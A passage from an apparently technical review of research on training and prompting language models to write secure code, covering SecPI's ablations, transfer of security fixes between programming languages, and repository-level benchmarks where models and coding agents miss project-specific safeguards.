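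The test is also small. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of CWEval tasks in each family, but the whole benchmark had only 118 usable tasks. If a family had 30 tasks, 8.9 points would amount to fewer than three. They ran the experiment on one model and report no repeated training runs. They also don't give a fully trained model's score on the same tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the usual gain remained when the family was left out of training.

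### What may have leaked between the families

One possible leak is CWE-20, improper input validation, which Wang and colleagues put in the injection family. This broad category includes failing to check a web address, but also failing to check a number before using it as a size or a position in a list. Fixes for the second kind of problem are close to memory-safety fixes. Problems labelled only with CWE-20 would have stayed in the injection training set, so a model trained on "injection" may have seen a good number of length and range checks.

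This would mainly inflate the result on memory-safety tasks, which is already the weaker one. The memory family also contains an input-validation weakness, CWE-129 (improper validation of an array index), but it is narrow and unlikely to be common in Python problems. Repeating the experiment without CWE-20 would show how much it matters.

The teacher's reasoning is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues excluded problems based on the CWEs listed by the filter model, which they had told to be very conservative, and about two-thirds of the problems have only one label. But they told the teacher, R1, to consider every weakness that might apply, and the published design has no step that removes traces mentioning the excluded family.

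Two published traces suggest that this happens. One, from the training data, is for a function that updates a Python package. It covers command injection, input validation, downloading code without an integrity check, and improper certificate validation. None of these is a memory-safety weakness, but the trace goes well beyond the obvious danger. The other trace comes from the fully trained QwQ 32B as it writes a C function that reads a file from a folder. The target weakness is path traversal, an injection type, but the model also lists two memory-safety types, CWE-120 and CWE-125. If R1 wrote similar lists for the injection problems, the student was trained on reasoning about buffer overflows before it was tested on them.

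A leak of this kind would differ from a leak of fixes. Python solutions contain no buffer checks to copy, so the student could at most have learned to consider memory errors, and would still have had to know how to prevent them in C. The gains would then show that the student can apply a fix it never saw in training, but not that it thinks of a danger without having been reminded of it. Wang and colleagues say they are releasing the traces, so anyone could test this by deleting those that mention the held-out family and training again.

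### Problems with no security content

The SecPI team ran ablations, changing one part of the method at a time, and one of these makes the split between families look less important. In it, they replaced the 1,327 problems with the same number of KodCode problems that the filter had judged irrelevant to security. They had R1 solve these under the same security prompt and trained QwQ 32B on the results. A further version used short competition exercises from LiveCodeBench that use no outside libraries.

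| Training problems, QwQ 32B on CWEval | Secure-pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Competition exercises | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| KodCode problems without security relevance | 55.8% | 83.4% |
| KodCode problems with security relevance | 62.2% | 87.5% |

Training on problems without security relevance raised the secure share by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for security-relevant ones. Training on injection problems had raised it by 26.0 points on memory-safety tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so the similarity between 25.9 and 26.0 may be a coincidence, but it suggests that knowing about injection contributed little. The student apparently learned to stop and look for weaknesses, which it can practise on problems that have none. That would explain why the training problems hardly need to come from the same weakness family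 as the test tasks. It is also the best evidence so far that security training can teach something like a general habit of care, which SVEN and SafeCoder did not teach.

The security-relevant problems still helped more with usable code, raising the secure-pass rate by 14.0 points, almost twice the 7.6 points from the other KodCode problems. The competition exercises lowered it. Wang and colleagues think that R1 had to invent security concerns for these exercises, so the student learned reasoning that had little to do with the code. On their account, training problems should resemble practical programming but need not involve security risks.

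These ablations come close to the control that the earlier studies lacked, but R1 had the security prompt in every version. A full control would train QwQ 32B on R1's solutions to the same problems, written under an ordinary prompt, to measure how much it gains just from imitating a stronger model's code. The 7.5-point gain from competition exercises is weak evidence that this effect is small, because those exercises are a poor stand-in for practical problems.

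In another ablation, QwQ 32B trained on reasoning it had written itself under SecPI's prompt. Its secure-pass rate rose by 8.6 points and its secure share by 17.4. No security knowledge came from outside, so the gain must come from using knowledge the model already had. With R1 as the teacher, the gains were larger, at 14.0 and 30.0 points, so the better teacher did help. Qwen 32B-D was a much worse teacher for QwQ 32B. Its traces raised the secure share by 17.8 points but left the secure-pass rate unchanged, because fewer programs worked.

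QwQ 32B gained almost 10 points in secure-pass rate and more than 20 in secure share after training on only 437 examples, a third of the set. Further examples brought smaller gains. This also suggests that the model learned one routine rather than hundreds of separate fixes, which should take more data.

### Traces with the correct weakness supplied

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told R1 the actual CWEs to avoid in each problem. A prompt of this kind worked better than any other they tried, including SecPI's own, when given directly to the untrained QwQ 32B, but it was much worse as a source of training data.

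For example, when the prompt for the function that updates a Python package names command injection, the model writes a trace that starts with this as a requirement and goes straight to the remedy, running the command without a shell. Under SecPI's prompt, the model first describes what the function has to do, then notes that running `pip` (Python's package installer) with an unchecked name could be dangerous, and only then identifies CWE-78. Both versions end with safe code.

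Both sets of traces contain the right fix, so they should have trained the student about equally well if it mainly learned fixes. The traces that also include identifying the security risk gave better results. This supports the idea that QwQ 32B had already learned the fixes but did not routinely look for risks before this training.

Wang and colleagues don't rule out a less interesting explanation. The student never sees the hint, so it trains on plain requests followed by reasoning that refers to a requirement not in the request. This may teach it to make up requirements or to recite a weakness at random. Training on traces with the hint and all mentions of it removed would distinguish the two explanations.

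The trained model's reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why its code is secure. A security-related word appeared in 45.5% of QwQ 32B's reasoning traces on CWEval before training and in all of them after. A keyword for the specific weakness that the task tests appeared in 14.5% before and 51.8% after. Nearly half the trained model's traces therefore lacked such a keyword, yet 87.5% of its working programs were secure. The keyword lists may be too short, or the model's general caution may prevent flaws it hasn't identified.

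The trained model can reason thoroughly and still write code with a security gap. In the file-reading task, its code rejects names that contain a slash, works out the full path and tries to confirm that it lies inside the permitted folder. But the code tests only whether the full path starts with the folder's path, so a link inside `/home/user/data` to a file in `/home/user/dataset` would pass.

### Whole server backends on BaxBench

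CWEval's tasks are single functions. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which a model writes the complete backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and answers requests. It combines 28 applications with 14 web frameworks in six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Each application has a precise specification of the requests it must handle, and the same tests work for every framework because they only send requests and check the responses.

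Security experts wrote the attacks, which cover 13 weakness types, an average of 3.3 per application. Some use only the public interface, such as a request for a file outside the permitted folder. Others inspect what the program leaves behind, for instance by trying to crack the passwords in its database. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a program may still have other flaws if every attack fails. In early 2025, the best model tested wrote working and secure backends for 35% of the tasks, and about half of the working backends were open to attack. The SecPI team shares several members with Vero and colleagues, so SecPI's developers knew this benchmark well.

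The open models in the SecPI study wrote too few working backends to measure a change in security, so Wang and colleagues first trained every model on the format. GPT-4o selected coding problems that could work in any language and turned them into 484 backend specifications with tests. Pairing each specification with each of the 14 frameworks gave 6,776 tasks. A reasoning model attempted each task twice, and the team kept the solutions that passed. The models trained on the format served as the baseline, so this extra training doesn't count towards SecPI's gains.

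| BaxBench, after format training | Secure-pass rate before SecPI | After | Secure share before SecPI | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 18.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 15.7% | 17.3% | 64.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 7.3% | 9.3% | 56.9% | 78.9% |
| Llama 70B-D | 8.1% | 10.1% | 52.5% | 86.0% |

The secure share rose by 17 to 34 points, but the secure-pass rate rose by only 2 to 4 because most of the backends don't work at all. Before SecPI, about 29 of every 100 backends from QwQ 32B worked, and 18 of those were secure. Afterwards, 26 worked and 22 of those were secure. Even if every working backend had become secure and none had stopped working, the secure-pass rate could have risen by only 11 points. Wang and colleagues advise caution about differences as small as 2 to 4 points. For Llama 70B-D, their prompt without any training gave a secure-pass rate of 10.2%, which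 was as good as with training.

In one of the tasks, the model writes a logging service in Go that should store one message per line. Before security training, QwQ 32B wrote each message to the file unaltered, so a user could fake extra entries by including line breaks. The trained model identified the weakness, CWE-117, and rejected messages with line breaks. SVEN's prefix had brought no clear gain on the CWE-117 scenario in SafeCoder's transfer test. But the trained model's reasoning could only protect backends it was able to write, and security training did not increase their number.

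### Comparison with PurpCode

PurpCode is the earlier method most like SecPI, since it also trains a model to reason about security. In its first stage, rule learning, the model learns to refer to explicit security rules as it reasons. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers and is meant to preserve general usefulness. The training is also meant to make the model refuse to help with attacks, as well as write secure code.

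In a case study in *PurpCode* (2025), the request requires running arbitrary code with Python's `exec`. PurpCode-32B considers what the user wants, then what could go wrong, and restricts the function to a predefined set of trusted snippets. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, briefly notes the risk but adds no protection. The developers describe PurpCode-32B's performance on secure code generation as nearly perfect.

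Wang and colleagues found much lower scores for PurpCode on their benchmarks. On CWEval, PurpCode had a secure-pass rate of 30.9% and a secure share of 64.1%, compared with 54.1% and 85.2% for Qwen 32B-D trained with SecPI. Its secure share was barely higher than that of Qwen 32B-D without security training (63.4%). On LiveCodeBench, PurpCode scored 26.3%, about half the SecPI model's score.

The comparison favours SecPI, because PurpCode started from a Qwen model that doesn't reason before answering and SecPI started from models that do. Wang and colleagues don't report the score of PurpCode's starting model, so we can't tell how much PurpCode's training improved it. On BaxBench, PurpCode had a higher secure-pass rate than Qwen 32B-D with SecPI (18.4% against 17.3%), although Wang and colleagues state that PurpCode's rate is lower than that of both SecPI models of similar origin. It is unclear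 whether PurpCode had the extra training on BaxBench's format, and if it didn't, its result there is more impressive.

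## From one programming language to another

All of SecPI's security training problems have Python solutions, yet the trained QwQ 32B escaped HTML correctly in C and kept forged entries out of a log in Go. A few studies have measured this transfer directly by training a model in one language and scoring the code it writes in another, and most report gains. The expected gain depends on the weakness, because only some fixes have a close equivalent in every language.

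### SQL injection and buffer overflows

The rule that a program shouldn't trust text from a user applies in any language, and so does the standard repair for SQL injection. Only the library calls differ. A function that removes a subscriber's email address needs these lines:

```
# Python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = %s", (email,))

// Java
PreparedStatement stmt =
    conn.prepareStatement("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = ?");
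stmt.setString(1, email);
stmt.executeUpdate();
```

The Java lines are adapted from a program by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, printed in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). In both versions the database treats the address as a value and never runs it as part of the command. But the Python line doesn't show that Java needs `prepareStatement` and `setString`, so a model trained only on the Python fix can write the Java one only if it learned those calls in pretraining. Most code models probably did, because Java database code is common, so the fine-tuning only has to make them choose the safe calls.

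A buffer overflow is harder to transfer. Copying a name takes some care in C:

```
char copy[20];
strcpy(copy, name);                        /* a long name runs past the end */
snprintf(copy, sizeof copy, "%s", name);   /* stops at the end */
```

In Python the same step is `copy = name`, which contains neither the flaw nor the fix. At most, training on Python could teach a model to consider how long an input might be. The model would still have to recognise that the length matters in C and be able to use `snprintf` or something like it.

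### SecPI's test in four other languages

Wang and colleagues trained four reasoning models on the Python problems and scored them separately on CWEval's C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks. The table compares the models' gains on those tasks, in percentage points, with their gains on the whole benchmark, which includes Python.

| | Secure-pass rate, four other languages | Secure-pass rate, all of CWEval | Secure share, four other languages | Secure share, all of CWEval |
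|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +31.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +5.3 | +7.2 | +19.2 | +21.8 |
| Qwen 14B-D | +6.1 | +7.5 | +23.7 | +21.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +4.5 | +8.4 | +18.5 | +18.9 |

Every model improved on both measures. The share of working code that was secure rose about as much in the four other languages as on the whole benchmark, which is good evidence that the routine of looking for weaknesses isn't specific to Python.

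The secure-pass rate is less encouraging, except for QwQ 32B. The other three models gained less outside Python than on the whole benchmark. The gap between Python and the other languages is wider than the table suggests, because most of the benchmark is not in Python. If Python accounts for about a fifth of the tasks, the gains on Python alone would be roughly 15 points for Qwen 32B-D, 13 for Qwen 14B-D and 24 for Llama 70B-D, and the gains in other languages would be between a fifth and a half as large.

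Training must also have made some programs stop working. If the number of working programs had stayed the same, the secure-pass and secure-share gains would be consistent only if 24% to 45% of the programs in these languages had worked before training, but 55% to 84% did on the whole benchmark. So part of the rise in the secure share came from vulnerable programs that stopped working, as it did on CWEval overall.

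Wang and colleagues report only one combined figure for the four languages. This is a serious gap, because the gains could be large in Go and JavaScript and close to zero in C. A Go or JavaScript task can involve the same weakness as a Python problem, with a fix that differs mainly in the name of a function, while the C and C++ tasks include buffer errors. The experiment that trained on injection and tested on memory safety doesn't show whether this is so, because its results are not split by language either.

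SecPI's gains in secure share on BaxBench also span six languages, but they are weaker evidence of transfer because the format training had recently exposed the models to all six.

### Other tests that train in one language and score another

In an early SafeCoder experiment, StarCoder-1B was trained on SVEN's pairs alone. On familiar weakness types in languages missing from those pairs, its security improved about half as much as it did when examples in those languages were added to the training data.

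*Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) reports a better result. Its method, Stream of Revision, trains a model to correct its own code as it writes. The training used only C and C++, and the test added Python, Java, JavaScript and C#. In those four languages, the model roughly matched rivals such as ProSec, whose security training had covered them. The paper concludes that the model learned "language-agnostic" patterns of vulnerability. Matching a rival trained in the target language is stronger evidence of transfer than beating an untuned model. But static checkers decided which programs were secure, so broken programs could have counted as successes.

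Chen and colleagues, who developed TSP, also trained on C and C++ alone, and report that their models wrote the fewest vulnerabilities of any method in all four target languages. The drop may still have been small, since TSP also came first on C and C++, where its gains on the Qwen models were small. The evidence that the models could still write correct code in the four languages comes from HumanEval, not from the security tasks.

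Prompting can carry security knowledge between languages without changing the weights. *RESCUE* gives the model relevant entries from a library of Python, C and C++ vulnerabilities. This raised DeepSeek-V3's scores by 21.1 points on CWEval's Go tasks and 15.9 points on its JavaScript tasks. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained only 4 to 6 points. The published percentages fit totals of 57 Go programs and 69 JavaScript programs per model, so those smaller gains amount to three or four programs each. DeepSeek-V3's gains are 12 Go programs and 11 JavaScript programs, which are harder to attribute to chance.

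Advice written for one language can also worsen results in another. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested prompt optimisers, programs that search automatically for the best instructions and worked examples to put in a prompt. Some of the resulting prompts improved results in one language and worsened them in another. One prompt included worked examples of secure C code regardless of the task's language, and the paper suggests that such advice transfers poorly to languages with different library functions or error handling. The test had only 48 tasks across five languages, so the result for any one language is uncertain.

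### Uneven gains when the training covers the language

A lower score in an untrained language doesn't necessarily mean that transfer failed, because scores also differ between languages covered in training. In an early example, *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) trained CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on 14,622 C and C++ files from real security fixes. They tested the models on 26 C scenarios and a C++ translation of each, so the tasks in the two languages were nearly identical.

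The security gains from fine-tuning were small, and CodeGen2 improved mostly in C while CodeLlama improved mostly in C++. Among programs that compiled, the best setting for CodeGen2 raised the secure share from 56.0% to 62.4% in C and from 62.4% to 64.2% in C++. CodeLlama hardly changed in C (60.4% to 60.7%) but rose from 59.7% to 65.1% in C++. Even CodeLlama's gain in C++ is doubtful, because only 527 of its 780 C++ programs compiled after training, compared with 643 before, and the number that both compiled and passed the security check fell from 384 to 343.

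A follow-up experiment varied the amount of training data for one weakness, buffer errors. As the data grew from 100 fixes to 507, CodeGen2's score rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C and fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++. CodeLlama's score fell slightly in C and rose in C++. Each score comes from at most 90 programs in three scenarios. Much of this pattern is probably noise, and the same concern applies to any claim about transfer between languages based on a test this small.

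Fine-tuning newer models gives larger gains, but the differences between languages remain. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, with separate training data for Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They took ten Python scenarios, rewrote them by hand in the other three languages, and generated ten programs per scenario.

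| Average over four fine-tuned models | Programs with a flaw before training (range) | Reduction in programs with a flaw | Reduction in total severity of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 43–59% | 87% | 88% |
| Python | 52–81% | 80% | 87% |
| JavaScript | 83–90% | 51% | 70% |
| Java | 73–87% | 41% | 75% |

Fine-tuning reduced flawed programs by 82% to 94% in Go but by only 28% to 52% in Java, depending on the model. These results should be close to a best case, because the researchers trained the models on secure answers to the same ten scenarios they used for testing.

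The checker accounts for some of the difference. CodeQL found CWE-20, improper input validation, more often than any other weakness in Java and JavaScript, where it made up 43% and 44% of the findings. In the Java program quoted above, one of the lines it flagged as CWE-20 is `stmt.setString(1, email)`, because the line sends untrusted data to an outside component. That line is the correct repair for SQL injection, so a model could learn the right fix in Java and still score badly. In Go, by contrast, CodeQL missed some flaws, so the team wrote a script to look for path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe loading of data, and one team member checked the programs by hand.

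The secure-pass rate would still have this problem if an analyser decided which programs were secure. CWEval runs an attack on each program, a method that depends much less on the language. This makes SecPI's result more trustworthy than most of the others, despite the missing breakdown.

### A warning from vulnerability detection

Other researchers train models to detect flaws in existing code. A detector judges a finished program, while a code model has to write one that works. A model could do one task well and the other poorly, so detection results can't settle whether secure coding transfers. They do illustrate how transfer can appear to succeed when it hasn't.

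Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on C and C++ programs and tested them on 2,740 Java programs, of which 1,325 were safe. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 76.3% of the safe programs as vulnerable. It flagged 86.6% after training on about 3,100 examples, and all of them after two passes through about 70,700 examples. Llama 3.1-8B already flagged 99.4% of the safe programs before training, so its results add little.

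The usual summary score, F1, hid this collapse. F1 combines the share of real flaws that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. It rose from 0.65 before training to 0.68 at the end, but a detector that flags every program in this test also scores 0.68, because about half the programs are vulnerable.

The results on weakness types absent from the C and C++ training data are the most relevant here. One such type is CWE-614, a cookie sent without the setting that restricts it to encrypted connections. Before training, Qwen3-8B caught 8% of these flaws and raised no false alarms. After the smaller training run it caught 97%, but it also flagged 81% of the safe programs. For CWE-501, in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data, detection rose from 25% to 93% and false alarms from 26% to 88%. Training had made the model more likely to flag any program, safe or not,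 so the higher detection rates don't show that it had learned about Java cookies from C.

Chen, Wang and colleagues think the model had memorised surface features of vulnerable C code, such as function names, and reacted to anything similar in Java. To test this, they gave the text-trained model each Java program as a syntax tree, a structured description of the code, instead of the source text. False alarms fell from 86.6% to 58.3%. But the model also caught fewer real flaws, 72% instead of 95%, so part of the improvement came from raising fewer alarms overall.

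Detection across languages doesn't always fail this way. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) converts Java, Python and C++ programs into a common form of syntax tree and adds information about what the code means. Its detectors reached F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.78 in a language they had not trained on, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 in the language they had. Training on C++ and testing on Java gave 80% accuracy, while a detector that flags everything would get 50% on a balanced test. Using the syntax tree alone gave results not far above chance.

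In code generation, the equivalent of a false alarm is a needless precaution that stops a program from working. A code model that had only become more cautious would write fewer vulnerabilities in every language, but also fewer working programs. SecPI's models did write fewer working programs, but their secure-pass rates still rose in the four other languages, so greater caution can't be the whole explanation.

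### Retraining a method in each language

Some studies claim that an approach works across languages because the developers trained it again in each one. This is useful to know, but it is a fact about the method and not about what a model has learned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a clear case in *CodeBC*, a model for writing smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Most contracts are in Solidity, a language with few paired examples of vulnerable and repaired code. CodeBC therefore learns from whole contracts that carry a label, secure or vulnerable, without needing a matching fix. Its developers started from CodeLlama and trained it in three stages:

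1. The model fills in missing sections of contracts, because most of the Solidity that general models write doesn't compile.
2. It learns to label contracts as secure or vulnerable.
3. It learns to write a contract from an instruction together with one of the two labels. A user then always supplies the secure label.

The developers report that it produced fewer vulnerabilities and more contracts that compile than the models they compared it to, and that its results in Python and C or C++ were similar to SVEN's. But all of the security knowledge for contracts came from Solidity data, so this isn't evidence that a model can apply what it learned in one language to another.

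Reentrancy, one of the weaknesses, also shows why Solidity might need its own examples. A vulnerable contract pays out a customer's balance before setting it to zero, so the customer's own contract can use each payment to request another withdrawal. The fix is to set the balance to zero before paying. A model that had learned from Python to distrust outside input would have no particular reason to do that, since the amount requested is valid each time.

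*VulKey* (2026) repairs vulnerable code using one model to choose a known repair pattern and another to write the patch. For a test in Java, its developers kept the patch-writing model that they had used for C and C++ but retrained the pattern-choosing model on Java. They describe the result as strong generalisation across languages "when adapted with language-specific expert knowledge". Because one model was retrained on Java, the test doesn't show how much the patch-writing model carried over from C and C++ and how much the retrained model contributed.

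## Why gains on short functions may not reach repositories

Most of the tests so far, across weakness types and languages, used prompts that contained everything a model needed to write safe code. But in an existing project, the safe choice may be to call a function that the project's developers wrote for that purpose, a flaw may depend on code in several files, and nearby code may have the same flaw.

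Five papers from 2025 and 2026 test models under these conditions, but none includes a model fine-tuned for security on short functions, such as SVEN, SafeCoder, PurpCode or SecPI. The closest result is SecPI's on BaxBench, whose tasks start without existing code. The view that gains will shrink in repositories is therefore an inference from how other models fail there and from what the tuned models seem to have learned.

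### A permission that the model cannot guess

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built CASE-Bench, a benchmark based on 144 published vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each of its 145 tasks, they took the project as it stood just before the vulnerability was fixed, removed the code that the fix changed, and asked a model to write the missing code from a description that doesn't mention security. A program counts as secure only if it passes the functional tests and a working attack on the original flaw fails.

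One task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system. The model has to complete a page for amending a patient's record. In the original version, any logged-in user could make the change (CWE-862, missing authorisation). The project has a permission for amendments, but the code that shows this is in another file:

```
// demographics.php: the permission that should apply
AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', '', 'write')

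// the page to complete: a different permission, used only to display the form
AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'trans')
```

The file the model is completing points to the wrong permission, and the two pages most like it, which list and print amendments, suggest that no check is needed because they don't have one.

Yu and colleagues gave six models three attempts each and varied only the extra material in the prompt.

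| Added to the file that the model had to complete | Secure programs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Project code chosen to help the program work (best of eleven methods) | 3 |
| General security knowledge from vulnerability databases | 1 |
| Code on the path from the web form to the database, with the checks along it | 6 |
| Only the code that experts had marked as relevant to security | 12 |

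The row for general security knowledge is closest to what fine-tuning supplies. With this advice, models added checks, but the wrong ones. Some checked only that the user was logged in, and the attacker was. Others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician in the functional tests. A model trained with SecPI might well identify CWE-862 here, but practice on short Python problems could not teach it that OpenEMR has a permission called `amendment`.

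Even with the right code in the prompt, a third of the programs failed. Four of them checked the permission only after the page had processed the request. Yu and colleagues picked this task because its results differed most between prompts, so it illustrates the problem but overstates its typical size.

### How often the project holds the answer

Yu and colleagues also sorted all 145 tasks by how much a safe solution depends on the project. Generic defences are enough in 41 tasks, 67 need a function from the project, and 37 depend on a project-specific rule, as in OpenEMR. Nearly all the access-control tasks are in this last group, while most memory-safety tasks need either a generic defence or a project function.

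With only the file to complete, the six models had a secure-pass rate of 12.6%. Adding the code that experts had marked as relevant to security raised it to 24.8%. The gain was 3.8 percentage points where a generic defence was enough, 14.8 where the task needed a project function, and 17.0 where it depended on a project rule. Security fine-tuning should therefore help on the 41 generic tasks much as it does on short functions, but on the other 104 the model often lacks information that training on other code can't provide.

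The types of failure also suggest that gains on short functions may not reach repositories. Among programs that worked but could be attacked, 13% omitted a generic defence in a task that needed nothing more. For 44%, the prompt did not include a suitable safeguard from the project. An automatic classifier assigned these labels, which can overlap and are sometimes wrong, but the difference is large. Security fine-tuning on short functions is most directly relevant to the 13%.

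CodeGuarder, which adds general security knowledge, may help more where generic checks often apply, as they do in memory-safety tasks. Its secure-pass rate was 5.6 points above the baseline on those tasks and 1.1 points above it on access control. Its overall gain of 4.2 points was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A flaw can also depend on several parts of a project. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 Java tasks from 30 repositories and traces how outside data reaches the place where it does harm. About a third of these paths stay within one function, but a fifth cross more than three function calls, and the longest crosses 34. SVEN and SafeCoder train on pairs in which the dangerous code and its repair are in the same function, so neither trains a model to follow data through a project.

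Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had secure-pass rates below 6% on RealSec-bench with one attempt per task. These successes are too few to show whether longer paths are harder. Most programs didn't work, and the best model passed the unit tests on only 16% of the tasks. The benchmark is also narrow, since 56% of its tasks concern unsafe log entries. It uses CodeQL and a panel of language models to judge security instead of running attacks. On CASE-Bench, Yu and colleagues found that static analysis missed 40% of the working programs that their attacks broke.

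CASE-Bench gives stronger evidence that protecting one function may not be enough. In 51 of its tasks, the original fix also changed other files, which stay vulnerable while the model works. Among the programs for these tasks that worked but could be exploited, 14% had protections in the code the model wrote but relied on an unchecked value from one of those files.

### SecRepoBench: what short-function methods could add

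*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) covers C and C++, the languages that also supply much of the earlier training data on memory errors. It has 318 tasks in 27 repositories, spanning 15 CWEs. Its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding inputs that crash open-source programs. For each task, Shen and colleagues removed part of a function that developers had once repaired, described the missing code without mentioning security, and renamed a variable so that a model couldn't simply recite the original. They then built the whole project with the model's code and checked that it passed the developers' own unit tests and didn't crash on an input that had crashed the vulnerable version.

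Shen and colleagues built SecRepoBench only from flaws whose fix changed a single function, so it leaves out repairs spread over several files. Each task also has only one crash input.

The study tested 29 models without an agent, giving each five related functions retrieved from the repository. It also tested 15 combinations of a model with an agent program that can explore and edit the project. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

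| SecRepoBench | Programs that work | Secure-pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 39.3% | 73% |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 64% |
| OpenAI o3 alone | 47.5% | 32.4% | 68% |
| OpenAI o3 with OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2% | 31.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code | 74.5% | 50.3% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite alone | 13.5% | 8.8% | 65% |
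| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 9.8% | 5.0% | 51% |

The best result, 53.5%, came from o3 with OpenHands, an open-source agent program. Access to the repository mainly helped models write working code. Across the 15 combinations, the share of working programs rose by an average of 18.3 points and the secure-pass rate by 13.7. GPT-5 wrote many more working programs with OpenHands than alone, but a smaller proportion of them were secure.

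The last two rows show why testing SVEN or SafeCoder on this benchmark might be uninformative. Both methods were built for small models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which Dai and colleagues used in their re-tests, writes working code for 13.5% of the tasks. If security training made all of that code secure and broke none of it, the secure-pass rate would rise by 4.7 points, or about 15 tasks. A low rate of working code also limited the results of SecPI's models on BaxBench.

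A stronger model would leave more room for improvement, and some of the remaining failures resemble those in security training data. Shen and colleagues found that when o3 with OpenHands wrote working but vulnerable programs, the most common problem was a missing safety check, followed by a check with faulty logic. In one task from the spell checker Hunspell, the agent read a letter from a word without checking that the position was inside the word, although it had access to the relevant code. SVEN's training pairs for out-of-bounds reads include this kind of repair, so security fine-tuning could plausibly help. It is less likely to help with the 27 tasks in which the code didn't compile, usually because the agent had used names that don't exist in the project.

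Shen and colleagues leave prefix tuning, instruction tuning and constrained decoding to future work, so SecRepoBench doesn't show whether any of these methods help. The closest available evidence, on instructions to write secure code, is mixed. On CASE-Bench, a security reminder raised the secure-pass rate by 1.3 points but lowered the share of working programs by 1.8 points, partly because some programs rejected harmless input. On RealSec-bench, a list of security guidelines helped some models and harmed others, often because their code no longer compiled. Reminders helped the newer agents described below much more.

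### What coding agents look for

A coding agent could in principle make up for missing information by searching the project. Yu and colleagues tested this with two agent programs, SWE-agent and Claude Code, using the models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents could explore and run the whole repository but edit only the missing code.

The models saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs, although they read 16 to 26 times as much project text as an ordinary prompt in the study contained. On tasks where the project also contained code with the same flaw, they saw that code in 43% to 51% of runs. Most of their searches (71%) named something functional, such as a file format. Another 9% named a security concept, and only 13% of all searches had a security purpose, whatever their wording.

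The agents' extra reading made programs work more often but did not make them more secure. Compared with the best fixed selection of project code for the same model, the agents' share of working programs was 2.7 to 7.1 points higher, while their secure-pass rate changed by −1.3 to +0.5 points.

Runs in which the agent saw and used the safeguard had a secure-pass rate of 34.5%, compared with 12.7% for runs in which it never saw the safeguard. The gap may overstate the safeguard's effect, since tasks with an easily found safeguard may also be easier in other ways. In 41% of the runs where the agent saw the safeguard, it didn't use it, and only 15.8% of those runs ended in working, secure code.

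The same shift, from lacking information to failing to apply it, appeared when Yu and colleagues chose the prompt's contents with security in mind. Compared with methods that select code to help the program work, the two security-aware methods cut failures caused by a safeguard missing from the prompt from 20.6 to 12.3 per hundred programs. Failures in which the prompt included the safeguard but the model ignored or misused it rose from 10.7 to 21.3.

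Security training might help with this second obstacle. A model that reviews its code for each possible weakness, as SecPI's models do, may be more likely to check whether a permission check comes before or after the change it should guard. The routine might also prompt an agent to search for an existing safeguard. But SecPI's training problems contain no project to search, so the data has no examples of a model recognizing that code needs a permission check and then looking for the project's own.

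Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on larger jobs in *SecureVibeBench*. They traced 105 memory flaws in 41 C and C++ projects to the change where a developer introduced each one, then gave an agent the project as it was before that change and asked it to do the same work. The developers' changes averaged 42.5 lines across about two files, in repositories averaging 2,800 files.

The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 23.8%. This 22.9-point gap somewhat overstates the security problem because it includes programs that a static analyser only flagged as suspicious. When Chen, Huang and colleagues checked 120 flagged programs by hand, about half were false alarms. But on more than half of the tasks, the agent failed to produce working code, secure or not.

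### Insecure code as a template

Security fine-tuning on isolated functions doesn't prepare a model for a project whose existing code is unsafe. In 74 of the 145 CASE-Bench tasks, there is such code elsewhere in the repository. When Yu and colleagues added one insecure example to the prompts for these tasks, which already contained the right safeguard, the share of programs that worked but could be attacked rose by 6.3 percentage points. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

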